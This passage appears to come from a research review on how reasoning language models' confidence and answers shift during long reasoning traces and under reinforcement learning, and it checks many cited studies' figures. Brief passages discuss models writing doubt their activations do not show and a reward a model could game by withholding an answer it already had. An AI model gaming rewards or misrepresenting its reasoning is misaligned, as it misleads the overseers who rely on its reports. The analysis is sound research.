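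### Why collecting lost answers gives no rate

Zhou, Ling and colleagues' figure of 67.5% is a share of losses, so it doesn't show how often a model with a correct answer loses it. Measuring that would also require counting the correct answers the model kept. The choice of total makes a large difference in Lotfi and colleagues' data, where the 19 solutions that the full-precision model abandoned make up 26% of its errors but only 3.8% of the 500 problems.

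Selecting traces that ended in a wrong answer also exaggerates how likely the model was to lose a correct answer it had earlier, because some of these losses were bad luck. Zhou, Rong and Lin found 12 traces in which a small model had a correct answer but ended on a wrong one. They had the model continue again from the first point where each trace had the correct answer. It kept that answer in 47.9% of the new continuations, so the chance of losing it was about half, although all 12 original traces had lost it.

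Caldarella and colleagues count losses over all questions, which avoids selecting traces by how they ended. But the count rises with the number of forced answers, because each one is another chance to record a correct answer that the model then loses.

### Continuing from 379 correct answers

For their main study, Zhou, Rong and Lin chose points in the traces without looking at how the traces ended. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In each trace, they took the first point within 2,048 tokens at which the forced answer was correct, which gave 379 points. The model then continued from each point four times, with the original settings and the remaining budget. Since the forced answers were all correct, the drop in accuracy after continuing shows how often the extra thinking lost a correct answer.

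On average, it lost 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and at 13, at least two lost it. The 12 points described above, 3% of the total, account for nearly half of the loss. At the other points, the model kept its answer 98.0% of the time.

They found the same concentration when they ran the model eight times on each of 367 problems. In 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%), the model had a correct answer early but finished with a wrong one. Lotfi and colleagues, who had GPT-5 read the traces, found a similar rate of 3.8% for the same model at full precision. The variance in these losses between problems was 2.6 times what chance would produce if every problem carried the same risk, and ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses.

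The fact that the model abandoned 3.6% of its answers doesn't by itself show that its credences drifted. By the 1 − f/2 bound from the budget experiments, a coherent model that abandons 3.6% of its answers can have an average credence in them of at most 0.982. A model that was 95% sure of its answers could therefore abandon that many and still be coherent.

Zhou, Rong and Lin's earlier test with false claims of an error used 90 of these points. Each inserted wrong answer was either one the model had produced for that problem or a whole number next to the correct answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model repeated the inserted answer 64.4% of the time, but when it continued reasoning, it ended on that answer only 5.0% of the time.

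If forced answers measured credence, the model's credence in the correct answer would predictably rise from 0.322 to 0.936 as it kept reasoning after the hint, which would be severe drift. It seems more likely that the forced answer often repeats the latest result in the text because the model hasn't had a chance to check it. Some of the brief flips in Datta and colleagues' sequences may have the same cause, since a model often states a tentative alternative and rejects it a sentence or two later.

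Zhou, Rong and Lin found a much lower upper limit on the benefit of stopping early than Caldarella and colleagues did. Perfect stopping would have added 1.8 points for the 1.5B model (two of 110 traces) and 2.5 points for the 7B model (two of 80), though it would also have saved 39% of the tokens. Caldarella and colleagues report gains of 20 to 33 points from a similar rule that also uses the answer key.

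The number of forced answers probably explains part of the difference. Zhou, Rong and Lin forced at most eight per trace, whereas Caldarella and colleagues forced one after every line, often hundreds per trace. Harder questions don't seem to be the main reason, because the 1.5B model lost an early correct answer in only 3.8% of traces on OlympiadBench, where it got only 48.8% right. The studies also used different models, and larger models might lose correct answers more often.

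### Which switches can be forecast

A model's activations partly predict whether it will switch answers again. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe's score was high enough saved 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than two points. One probe trained on all four tasks worked about as well as a separate probe for each.

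The model's written text is a less consistent guide. In *Reasoning Theater*, the model reconsidered twice as often near a 20% shift in its confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but showed no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer. The ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model then committed to that answer (0.15 overall and 0.22 within a trace).

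Zhou, Ling and colleagues report much higher correlations with lost answers on AIME, of 0.71 for hesitation words and 0.78 for the number of answer changes. But a model that loses a correct answer has changed its answer at least once, so if the count covers the whole trace, it partly records the loss instead of predicting it.

Being able to predict that a model will probably switch answers doesn't show that its credences drift predictably. A coherent reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in its favourite answer is more likely to switch than one with a credence of 0.99, and both can know this. Only a foreseeable net change in credence, up or down, would violate the rule that a coherent reasoner's current credence equals its expected future credence.

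Brief flips do have a predictable direction, since many switches soon reverse. In Datta and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B undid 56% of its switches within a few sentences on multiple-choice questions and 48% on numerical ones, calculated by dividing flips by switches. By the same bound, a coherent model's average credence in its new answer immediately after a switch could be at most 0.72 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.76 on the numerical ones. If it was higher, the model's credence drifted. The experimenters could check this on multiple-choice questions by recording the probability of each option as well as which option is most probable.

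In the six small models that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested, most switches that changed whether an answer was correct went from wrong to right. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that switches from right to wrong become more common than the reverse in R1-32B after about 7,000 tokens, but their counts are inconsistent. They define each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the changes counted from 1,000 tokens should include those counted from 12,000. Yet they list 31 changes from right to wrong starting at 1,000 tokens and 79 starting at 12,000.

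The losses are most predictable for particular problems. At the 12 points where the original trace ended wrong, a coherent model that expected to lose its answer 52% of the time could have an average credence of at most 0.74 in that answer. If the model was as sure there as it was elsewhere, its credence in those answers drifted downwards by a predictable amount. Zhou, Rong and Lin recorded whether the answers were right but not how probable the model considered them, so their data can't show whether this happened.

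Running the model several times to identify such problems takes several times the computation of solving each problem once. Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried a method that needs less computation, a small network that used the model's activations to predict when the answer would get worse and then stopped the trace. This lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy from 77.3% to 74.5%, so the network prevented a correct answer more often than it preserved one.

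## Confidence readings along the trace

A record of answer switches leaves out how far the underlying probabilities moved. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues record the probabilities. For a point k tokens into a trace, they define

pₖ(a) = P(the final answer is a | the question and the first k tokens),

and they call the sequence from p₀ to the end of the trace an answer-distribution trajectory. To estimate it, they let the model continue 16 times from every sixteenth token and count the answers. They did this for sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on school arithmetic, science questions and competition algebra. Only one of the sixteen is a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and no trace ran past 600 tokens.

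They sort traces by when the correct answer was the most probable one. In traces that ended correctly, it led throughout ("stable success"), overtook an answer that led at the start ("rescue"), or lost the lead and regained it ("detour success"). In traces that ended wrong, it never led, led at the start and then lost the lead ("escape"), or took the lead partway through and then lost it ("failed rescue"). Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these types. Traces from one model on one test set also varied more than the models' averages did. For example, the point at which some answer reached a probability of 0.8 and stayed there had a standard deviation of 32% of the trace's length within a model and test set, compared with 16% between models.

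None of these shapes is evidence of drift, because a forecast of the model's own final answer automatically obeys the rule. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.7, 30% of traces must end on something else, and most of those will count as escapes. The spread of probability over answers, measured by entropy, must also shrink or stay level on average as a trace proceeds, so a narrowing spread is not a sign of overconfidence.

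Sampling error complicates the comparison between models. If two answers each keep a true probability of 0.5, estimates from 16 continuations per reading would still move by about 0.14 on average from one reading to the next. At a probability of 0.95, they would move by about 0.06. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that the most accurate combinations of model and test moved less and settled earlier than the rest. Sampling error may explain part of this gap, since accurate models tend to have probabilities near 1.

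### Confidence in the answer the model ends with

A method that needs less computation follows one answer and reads its probability directly from the model's next-token scores. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) did this in *The Cost of Reasoning* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took traces from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures. They cut each trace at many points, opened the answer field, and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. This probability rose along the trace at almost the same rate whether the eventual answer was right or wrong.

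Welch and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence, but a coherent and calibrated reasoner can produce the same pattern if the experimenter chooses which answer to track after seeing how the trace ended. In the prime number example, credence in the final answer rises by 0.3 in every trace, even though 10% of the "prime" answers and 30% of the "composite" answers are wrong.

Comparing final confidence with accuracy shows how much of a rise in confidence is overconfidence. Welch and colleagues report this comparison as a calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. For the same model and test set, the error was 0.214 without reasoning and 0.224 with it, while accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4%. If every group was overconfident, average confidence in the answer given rose from 85.0% to 92.8%. Better accuracy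 matches 6.8 points of that 7.8-point rise, so only one point is additional overconfidence, and the model was already very overconfident before it reasoned.

Another model, InternVL3-9B, did much worse on the same questions. Its calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while its accuracy slipped from 63.7% to 62.6%. On the same assumption, its confidence rose by about 14 points without any gain in accuracy, and selection of the final answer can't explain that rise.

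Whether reasoning harms calibration also depends on how one reads confidence. Welch and colleagues compared three ways of reading it on four models and four test sets. These counts come from their published error figures.

| Reading of confidence | Error fell with reasoning | Error rose with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked whether it is confident | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
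| Share of ten sampled answers that agree with the majority | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Welch and colleagues attribute the first row to what they call implicit answer conditioning. By the end of a trace, the text has usually stated or implied the answer, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict. Their high probability then indicates that the answer fits the trace, not that it is correct. Agreement between samples avoids this problem because each sample comes from a separate trace. In the notation above, it estimates p₀ for the most common answer.

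They tested the explanation by replacing every mention of the eventual answer in a trace with a placeholder and measuring the answer's probability again. They scored how well the probability separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 after reasoning. Hiding the answer raised it to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, the score was 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 after reasoning, and hiding the answer raised it only to 0.200. Mentions of the answer therefore account for most of the drop when the answer is a word or two, but for little of it in mathematics, where the steps can imply an answer without stating it.

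The same weakness affects any study that reads credences from token probabilities after a long trace. In an extreme case, Welch and colleagues repeatedly asked the Qwen model to reason and answer again with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. A regression on those readings would show strong entrenchment, although the model may only have been repeating itself.

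### What reasoning adds to a forecast

Forecasts of real events are a useful contrast because the prompt often contains most of the evidence the model will get. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of open models trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They asked the 32-billion-parameter version each question ten times with its usual reasoning and ten times with an empty reasoning block, which forced an immediate answer.

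The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the 302 test questions. On two sets of questions unlike the training data, it matched on 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and returned the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these cases, the right answer was not among the candidates the model considered.

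Sarfati and colleagues read the model's scores at the start of the answer, with and without the reasoning before it. The leading candidate was more probable with the reasoning on 67% of questions. A coherent reasoner also becomes more confident when thinking improves its answers, but here accuracy hardly improved, so a large average rise in probability would be overconfidence. The 67% figure doesn't show how large the average rise was. The measurement also has the weakness that Welch and colleagues identified, because the reasoning usually mentions the answer.

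By contrast, stated confidence gives no sign that reasoning inflated the model's confidence. On each question, the model stated nearly the same confidence after reasoning as it did without reasoning, with no systematic shift. That is roughly what a 1.9-point gain in accuracy would justify. Its stated confidence may have been too high from the start, though. The 8-billion-parameter version stated about 50% on average and was right about 37% of the time.

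The smaller model changes a third of its answers, but that doesn't show incoherence either. By the 1 − f/2 bound, a coherent model that changes this many can have an average credence of up to about 0.83 in its immediate answers, well above the confidence the smaller model states.

These findings may not extend to mathematics, where a model can work out the answer from the question alone. A forecaster may lack an article it needs, and more thinking can't supply it. The smaller forecaster was right on 86–94% of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when they didn't.

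### Reading correctness from activations

Probes read a model's activations, so they don't depend on how the model words its statements or on how its earlier text influences its next words. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes can predict from these activations whether each intermediate answer in a trace is correct, and that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated. Using the probe to stop traces early saved a significant number of tokens. Without early stopping, the models often kept checking correct answers to which the probe gave a high probability.

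That extra checking wastes tokens, but it breaks the rule only if it moves credence predictably. One could test this by taking the probe's reading before and after each recheck and seeing whether it changes more, on average, than accuracy does.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the forecaster's final answer would be right. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations late in the trace had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, its answers were right only 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, they were right 44% of the time.

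The gap between the two errors is weaker evidence than it appears that the model had information missing from its stated confidence. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.756 and 0.758, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Both carry about the same information, and the probe has a lower error because it was trained to use the right scale. A simple correction that turned every stated 93% into 70% might do as well. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues applied such a correction to a model already trained for calibration, and its corrected confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, so in that test the activations held additional information.

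Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the late probe did. Reasoning therefore added little to what the probes could detect about which forecasts would come true.

### Where written doubt and internal belief come apart

A trace can contain expressions of doubt that the activations don't show. *Reasoning Theater* compares activation probes, forced answers and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at the same points in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The probes predict which option the model will finally choose, and Gemini predicts the same thing using only the text so far.

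On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answer could identify the final choice from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The study measures the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise along the trace, so zero means they rise at the same rate.

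| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's text therefore keeps pace with its activations on hard questions, while GPT-OSS 120B's text lags on both sets. Among smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the gap on MMLU was narrower early in the trace. The probe for the smallest model began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half, which suggests that this model needed the reasoning to reach an answer.

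In one trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. In another trace, about a Python command, the model first favoured the answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38 it noticed the difference between versions, and the text and the probe's reading changed together.

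Written doubt usually accompanies real uncertainty, though. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's reading stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization made up 2.0% of all steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Part of this difference comes from this grouping, since a trace in which the model really changed its mind can't be in the first group.

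The mismatch could also arise without any pretence. A probe that predicts the final choice measures how likely the model is to answer B, not how likely it thinks B is to be correct. The reasoner in the prime number example has a credence of only 0.6 before its test, but if it couldn't run the test, it would certainly answer "prime". A perfect probe of its final choice would then read 100%, even though written doubt about whether the number is prime would be honest. To show that a model wrote doubts it didn't have, an experimenter would need a probe of correctness that was calibrated on the same questions and also read close to 100%.

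The reasoning text can also leave out influences on the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases the removal moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because each stated probability was an average over three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, two such averages will differ by more than 0.05 about half the time even when the article has no effect. When they inserted a fabricated article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it openly on 81% of questions, and adopted the claim without citing it on 2.5%.

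### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) has the title closest to this question, but its evidence is some of the weakest. The study asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions with no, light, medium or heavy reasoning, then state its confidence. The prompts described the amount of reasoning in words without enforcing a token count. For lack of resources, a larger model was tested only without reasoning. Of 1,368 responses, 574 were usable. Responses that hedge in words instead of giving a number drop out of the data, which favours confident responses.

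The table gives the results for the small model. The third column is the sum of accuracy and the published gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Implied average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
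| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns are inconsistent. Calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence group, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap. A gap of 0.245 rules out an error of 0.015, and the figures in the other three rows are impossible for the same reason.

Even taken at face value, neither column supports the claim that calibration first improves and then worsens with more reasoning. The published error rises from no reasoning to light reasoning and then falls twice. The overall gap is half as large with heavy reasoning as with none, because accuracy rises by 28 points while confidence, already near its ceiling, rises by 3. Hiremath and Hiremath call their findings preliminary and explain them by saying that a model commits to a first hypothesis and then gathers support for it whether or not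 it is true. That would be real drift, but the explanation assumes that the model keeps its first answer as it reasons, which fits badly with such a large gain in accuracy.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, provide stronger evidence that longer thinking raises confidence. They took sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where scientists label each finding as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to supply the hidden labels. A second set used the five grades of evidence that the World Health Organization's cancer agency gives to possible causes of cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident, relative to the experts, as its thinking budget increased. They take the cancer data to suggest that their results extend beyond climate science.

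This design comes close to testing the rule directly. The model rates the same claims at every budget, and its average rating moves in one direction. Anyone who had seen these results could predict that the model would rate a new batch of climate statements as more certain after more thinking.

A label is a best guess, so it can shift predictably without any error. Suppose the four climate labels are scored from 0 to 3, and a reasoner gives "medium" a probability of 0.4, "high" 0.35 and "very high" 0.25. It answers "medium", which scores 1, but its expected score is 1.85, so its answers will rise on average as it learns the true labels. However, a reasoner that was learning the true labels would also match the experts more often, and Lacombe and colleagues report diminishing and then negative returns to longer thinking. The result still comes from a single model, which was estimating the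 experts' confidence instead of stating its own. Asking the model for its own probability that each statement is true would remove the second limitation.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that overconfidence rises on a narrower set, the questions a model got wrong at every reasoning level. From low to high reasoning, the calibration error on these questions grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. A coherent reasoner's confidence can also rise on such questions. In the prime number example, when a composite number passes the test, the reasoner wrongly answers "prime" both before and after, and its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The rise would count against a model only if its confidence also rose more than its accuracy over all questions.

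Slow, deliberate thinking can also improve the calibration of stated confidence, according to a 2025 paper on text-only models by Yoon and colleagues, which Welch and colleagues cite. In Welch and colleagues' experiments, the models' stated confidence became better calibrated in 10 of 16 cases, though it became worse calibrated for all four models on general-knowledge questions about images. Calibration therefore doesn't change in the same direction across all of these results. The clearest increases in overconfidence come from token probabilities, which the trace itself distorts, and from questions of knowledge and judgment, where a model without search has no new facts to find.

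Confidence stated before thinking can also measure something different from confidence stated afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before thinking, a model can only say how likely it is to solve the question, while afterwards it can say how likely its particular answer is to be right. The second number can reasonably be higher than the first in a single trace, since a successful attempt should raise confidence. But the first number is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, so it should equal the average of the second over many attempts at the same question.

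Suppose a model reports 0.6 confidence before thinking, then answers the question in 50 separate attempts, reporting an average confidence of 0.8 at the end. An experimenter can measure this drift of 0.2 without interrupting a trace or training a probe. Counting the correct attempts would show which estimate was wrong. If about 30 of the 50 were correct, thinking made the model overconfident, and if about 40 were correct, it was underconfident at the start.

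## Training comparisons: does reinforcement learning cause the drift?

A model's confidence could drift predictably over a trace because of how developers trained it. Rewarding only correct final answers might teach a model to sound certain, to keep checking an answer it already has, or to think for a certain length whatever the question. The drift could also come from how language models produce text. A model conditions each new sentence on the previous ones, so a tentative early claim becomes part of what it reasons from. Models also learn to write from human text, and He and colleagues point out that they pick up human cognitive biases that way.

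If the reward causes the drift, the drift should be small before reinforcement learning, grow during it, and shrink when trainers change the reward. If ordinary text generation causes it, models without reinforcement learning should drift too.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states its confidence next to its answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states 0.6 or 0.99, so training does not favor the accurate number.

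Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the reward. If the model states confidence q, it receives

1(right) − (q − 1(right))²,

where 1(right) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the chance of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. In the example, the model expects 0.36 if it states 0.6 and 0.21 if it states 0.99. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

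A model might try to avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. That earns 0, while an honest model earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so giving the answer most likely to be right still earns the most. Damani and colleagues note that some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest model in the example would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

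The binary reward does affect the probabilities with which a model writes its answers. Suppose its credence is 0.6 in answer A and 0.4 in answer B. If it picks answers in those proportions, it is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always writes A, it is right with probability 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of writing A toward 1, even though the model has learned nothing new about A. If that probability is read as a credence, the model will look extremely overconfident.

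The reward can also affect length through how the training algorithm scales its updates. GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, usually divides the update for each response by the response's length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens is then discouraged a tenth as much per token as a wrong response of 1,000. A variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division, and Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Know When to Stop* that this shortens incorrect responses.

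### Confidence before and after training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, using GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps and tracked its confidence. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

These numbers don't fit the rest of the paper. After training, the model got at most 42.5% of AIME 2024 right, so an average confidence of 0.98 implies a calibration error of at least 0.55. But the published errors are 0.370 when the researchers read confidence from token probabilities and 0.515 when the model states it. The rising curve probably measures something else, perhaps the average probability of each token in the response. If so, it shows that training made the model's writing more predictable, but not that the model became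 surer of its answers.

Stated confidence allows a clearer comparison. The table below covers three studies that measured it before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after training with RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make certain questions unanswerable. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and six other question sets. The last column adds accuracy to calibration error. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model was overconfident in every confidence group, and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

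| Study and model | Tested on | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Error with RLCR | Implied confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Training task | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Other subjects | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
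| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Other subjects | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.90 → 0.95 |

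Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error every time on the kind of question a model trained on, because accuracy rose a lot and confidence was already too high to rise much. On other subjects the error rose every time, as accuracy fell or barely improved while implied confidence rose by 3 to 10 points. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their figures support this only outside the training task.

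Training also made the model's stated confidence worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones in every row except Lee and Lee's for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the score for this fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance.

Ma and colleagues argue that an overconfident model can't avoid a conflict between accuracy and calibration, because any training step that raises its accuracy makes its calibration worse. Their derivation holds fixed the accuracy that confidence must match. If that accuracy changes too, the conclusion reverses. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its traces, and states 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If training raises the share of right traces to 50% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 0.90 and the excess shrinks to 0.40. Making correct traces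 more common can't widen the gap, because this can't raise average confidence by more than one point for each point of accuracy. The extra confidence on unfamiliar subjects must therefore come from something else, such as a habit of certainty that training rewards on subjects where the model is usually right and that carries over to subjects where it isn't.

### High confidence before any of this training

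Most of the overconfidence in the table was there at the start. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. These models had already gone through their developers' own training, so the finding doesn't show what confidence a model would state after learning only to predict text.

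The model's prior over confidence levels is hard to change because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If a model states 0.6 once in 1,000 responses, a group of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of including a 0.6. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

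*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result across successive stages of a training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on general-knowledge questions with a reward for correctness and a Brier term. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so the result shows that calibration doesn't emerge easily from such a reward, but doesn't rule it out.

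Several 2026 methods try to get around the prior:

- Wang, Luo and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples with a spread of confidence values, and only then begin reinforcement learning. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and whether that response was right. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its right responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, which average 0.6. This start improved calibration for all five training methods they tested, with comparable accuracy.
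- Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, stop the model from writing a number at all. They reserve two tokens, take the relative probability of one against the other as the confidence, and adjust it directly toward the observed outcomes. Stated numbers had clustered on fewer than ten effective values, in the untrained model as well as after training with RLCR. The new readout spreads over the whole range, and they report the best accuracy and calibration among the methods they compared.
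- Lee and Lee ask the model for confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. For right answers, their reward penalizes a mismatch between the two numbers, and for wrong answers it penalizes confidence in the reasoning. Calibration error for Qwen3-8B was 0.15 on mathematics and 0.17 on other subjects, against 0.16 and 0.22 with RLCR.
- Ma and colleagues apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the number that follows. The average error was 0.128, slightly below RLCR's 0.139, and accuracy was 60.8% against 56.5%.

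Since the reward can lower confidence this much, a different reward would probably also change how confidence develops along a trace. But all of these methods score the number the model gives after it finishes thinking.

### Calibration at the end and drift along the way

Calibrating a model's final confidence may leave drift in place or even create it. After RLCR training, Damani and colleagues' model was right on 62.1% of its training task and nearly calibrated, so it stated about 0.62 on average. If it had still forecast 0.93 before thinking, as the original model did, its confidence would have fallen by a predictable 0.31. The model with ordinary training stated almost 1.00 every time. If it would also have stated that before thinking, it had no drift, although it was wrong 37% of the time.

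Two studies look inside the trace. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems:

- with supervised fine-tuning on correct traces from a larger model
- with reinforcement learning
- with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and learns from the larger model's probabilities for each token

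They measured how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were before, during and after each trace, and whether higher concentration went with right answers. Before any reasoning, concentration separated solvable from unsolvable problems with a score of 0.594 in the original model and 0.644 after distillation. After reinforcement learning the score was 0.320, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more certain of its first token on problems it went on to fail.

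By the end of the trace, the order of the models had changed. Li and colleagues took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem, then repeated it with only the 10% of traces that had the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model with reinforcement learning and fell by about five points for each of the other two trained models. The reinforcement learning model's confidence became informative only after it had committed to an approach. Training therefore changes where in a trace confidence is informative. However, the scores depend only on how confidence ranks problems or traces, so they would not change if a model's confidence rose by 0.2 on everything. This means they don't measure strict calibration or drift.

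Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, come closer to recording confidence during training. They forced answers at eleven evenly spaced points in each trace and counted how often these matched the final answer. They called a trace prematurely confident if the match rate was high from the beginning. These traces had more logical flaws than other traces, with 0.47 per trace against 0.17 on everyday knowledge questions, but the gap was smaller on graduate-level science, at 2.78 against 2.50.

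Gai and colleagues then trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On hard puzzles, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model commit early. The researchers explain that the model rarely wrote traces that built up to an answer, so training had few to reinforce. Larger pretrained models were also more prone than smaller ones to commit early before any reinforcement learning. On this account, training amplifies habits the model already has, much as it does with stated confidence.

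A model that commits to an answer at once and never wavers doesn't drift, however poor its reasoning. Gai and colleagues' proposed remedy carries more risk of drift, because it rewards traces in which early forced answers are mostly wrong and later ones mostly right. Training with this reward raised accuracy on hard Countdown puzzles by 42 points, so much of the change was real improvement. But a model could also earn part of the reward by withholding an answer it already had. Its forced answers would then become more accurate by a predictable amount on every question, and an experimenter who measured credence from them would find drift caused by the reward.

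### Training against abandoning a solution

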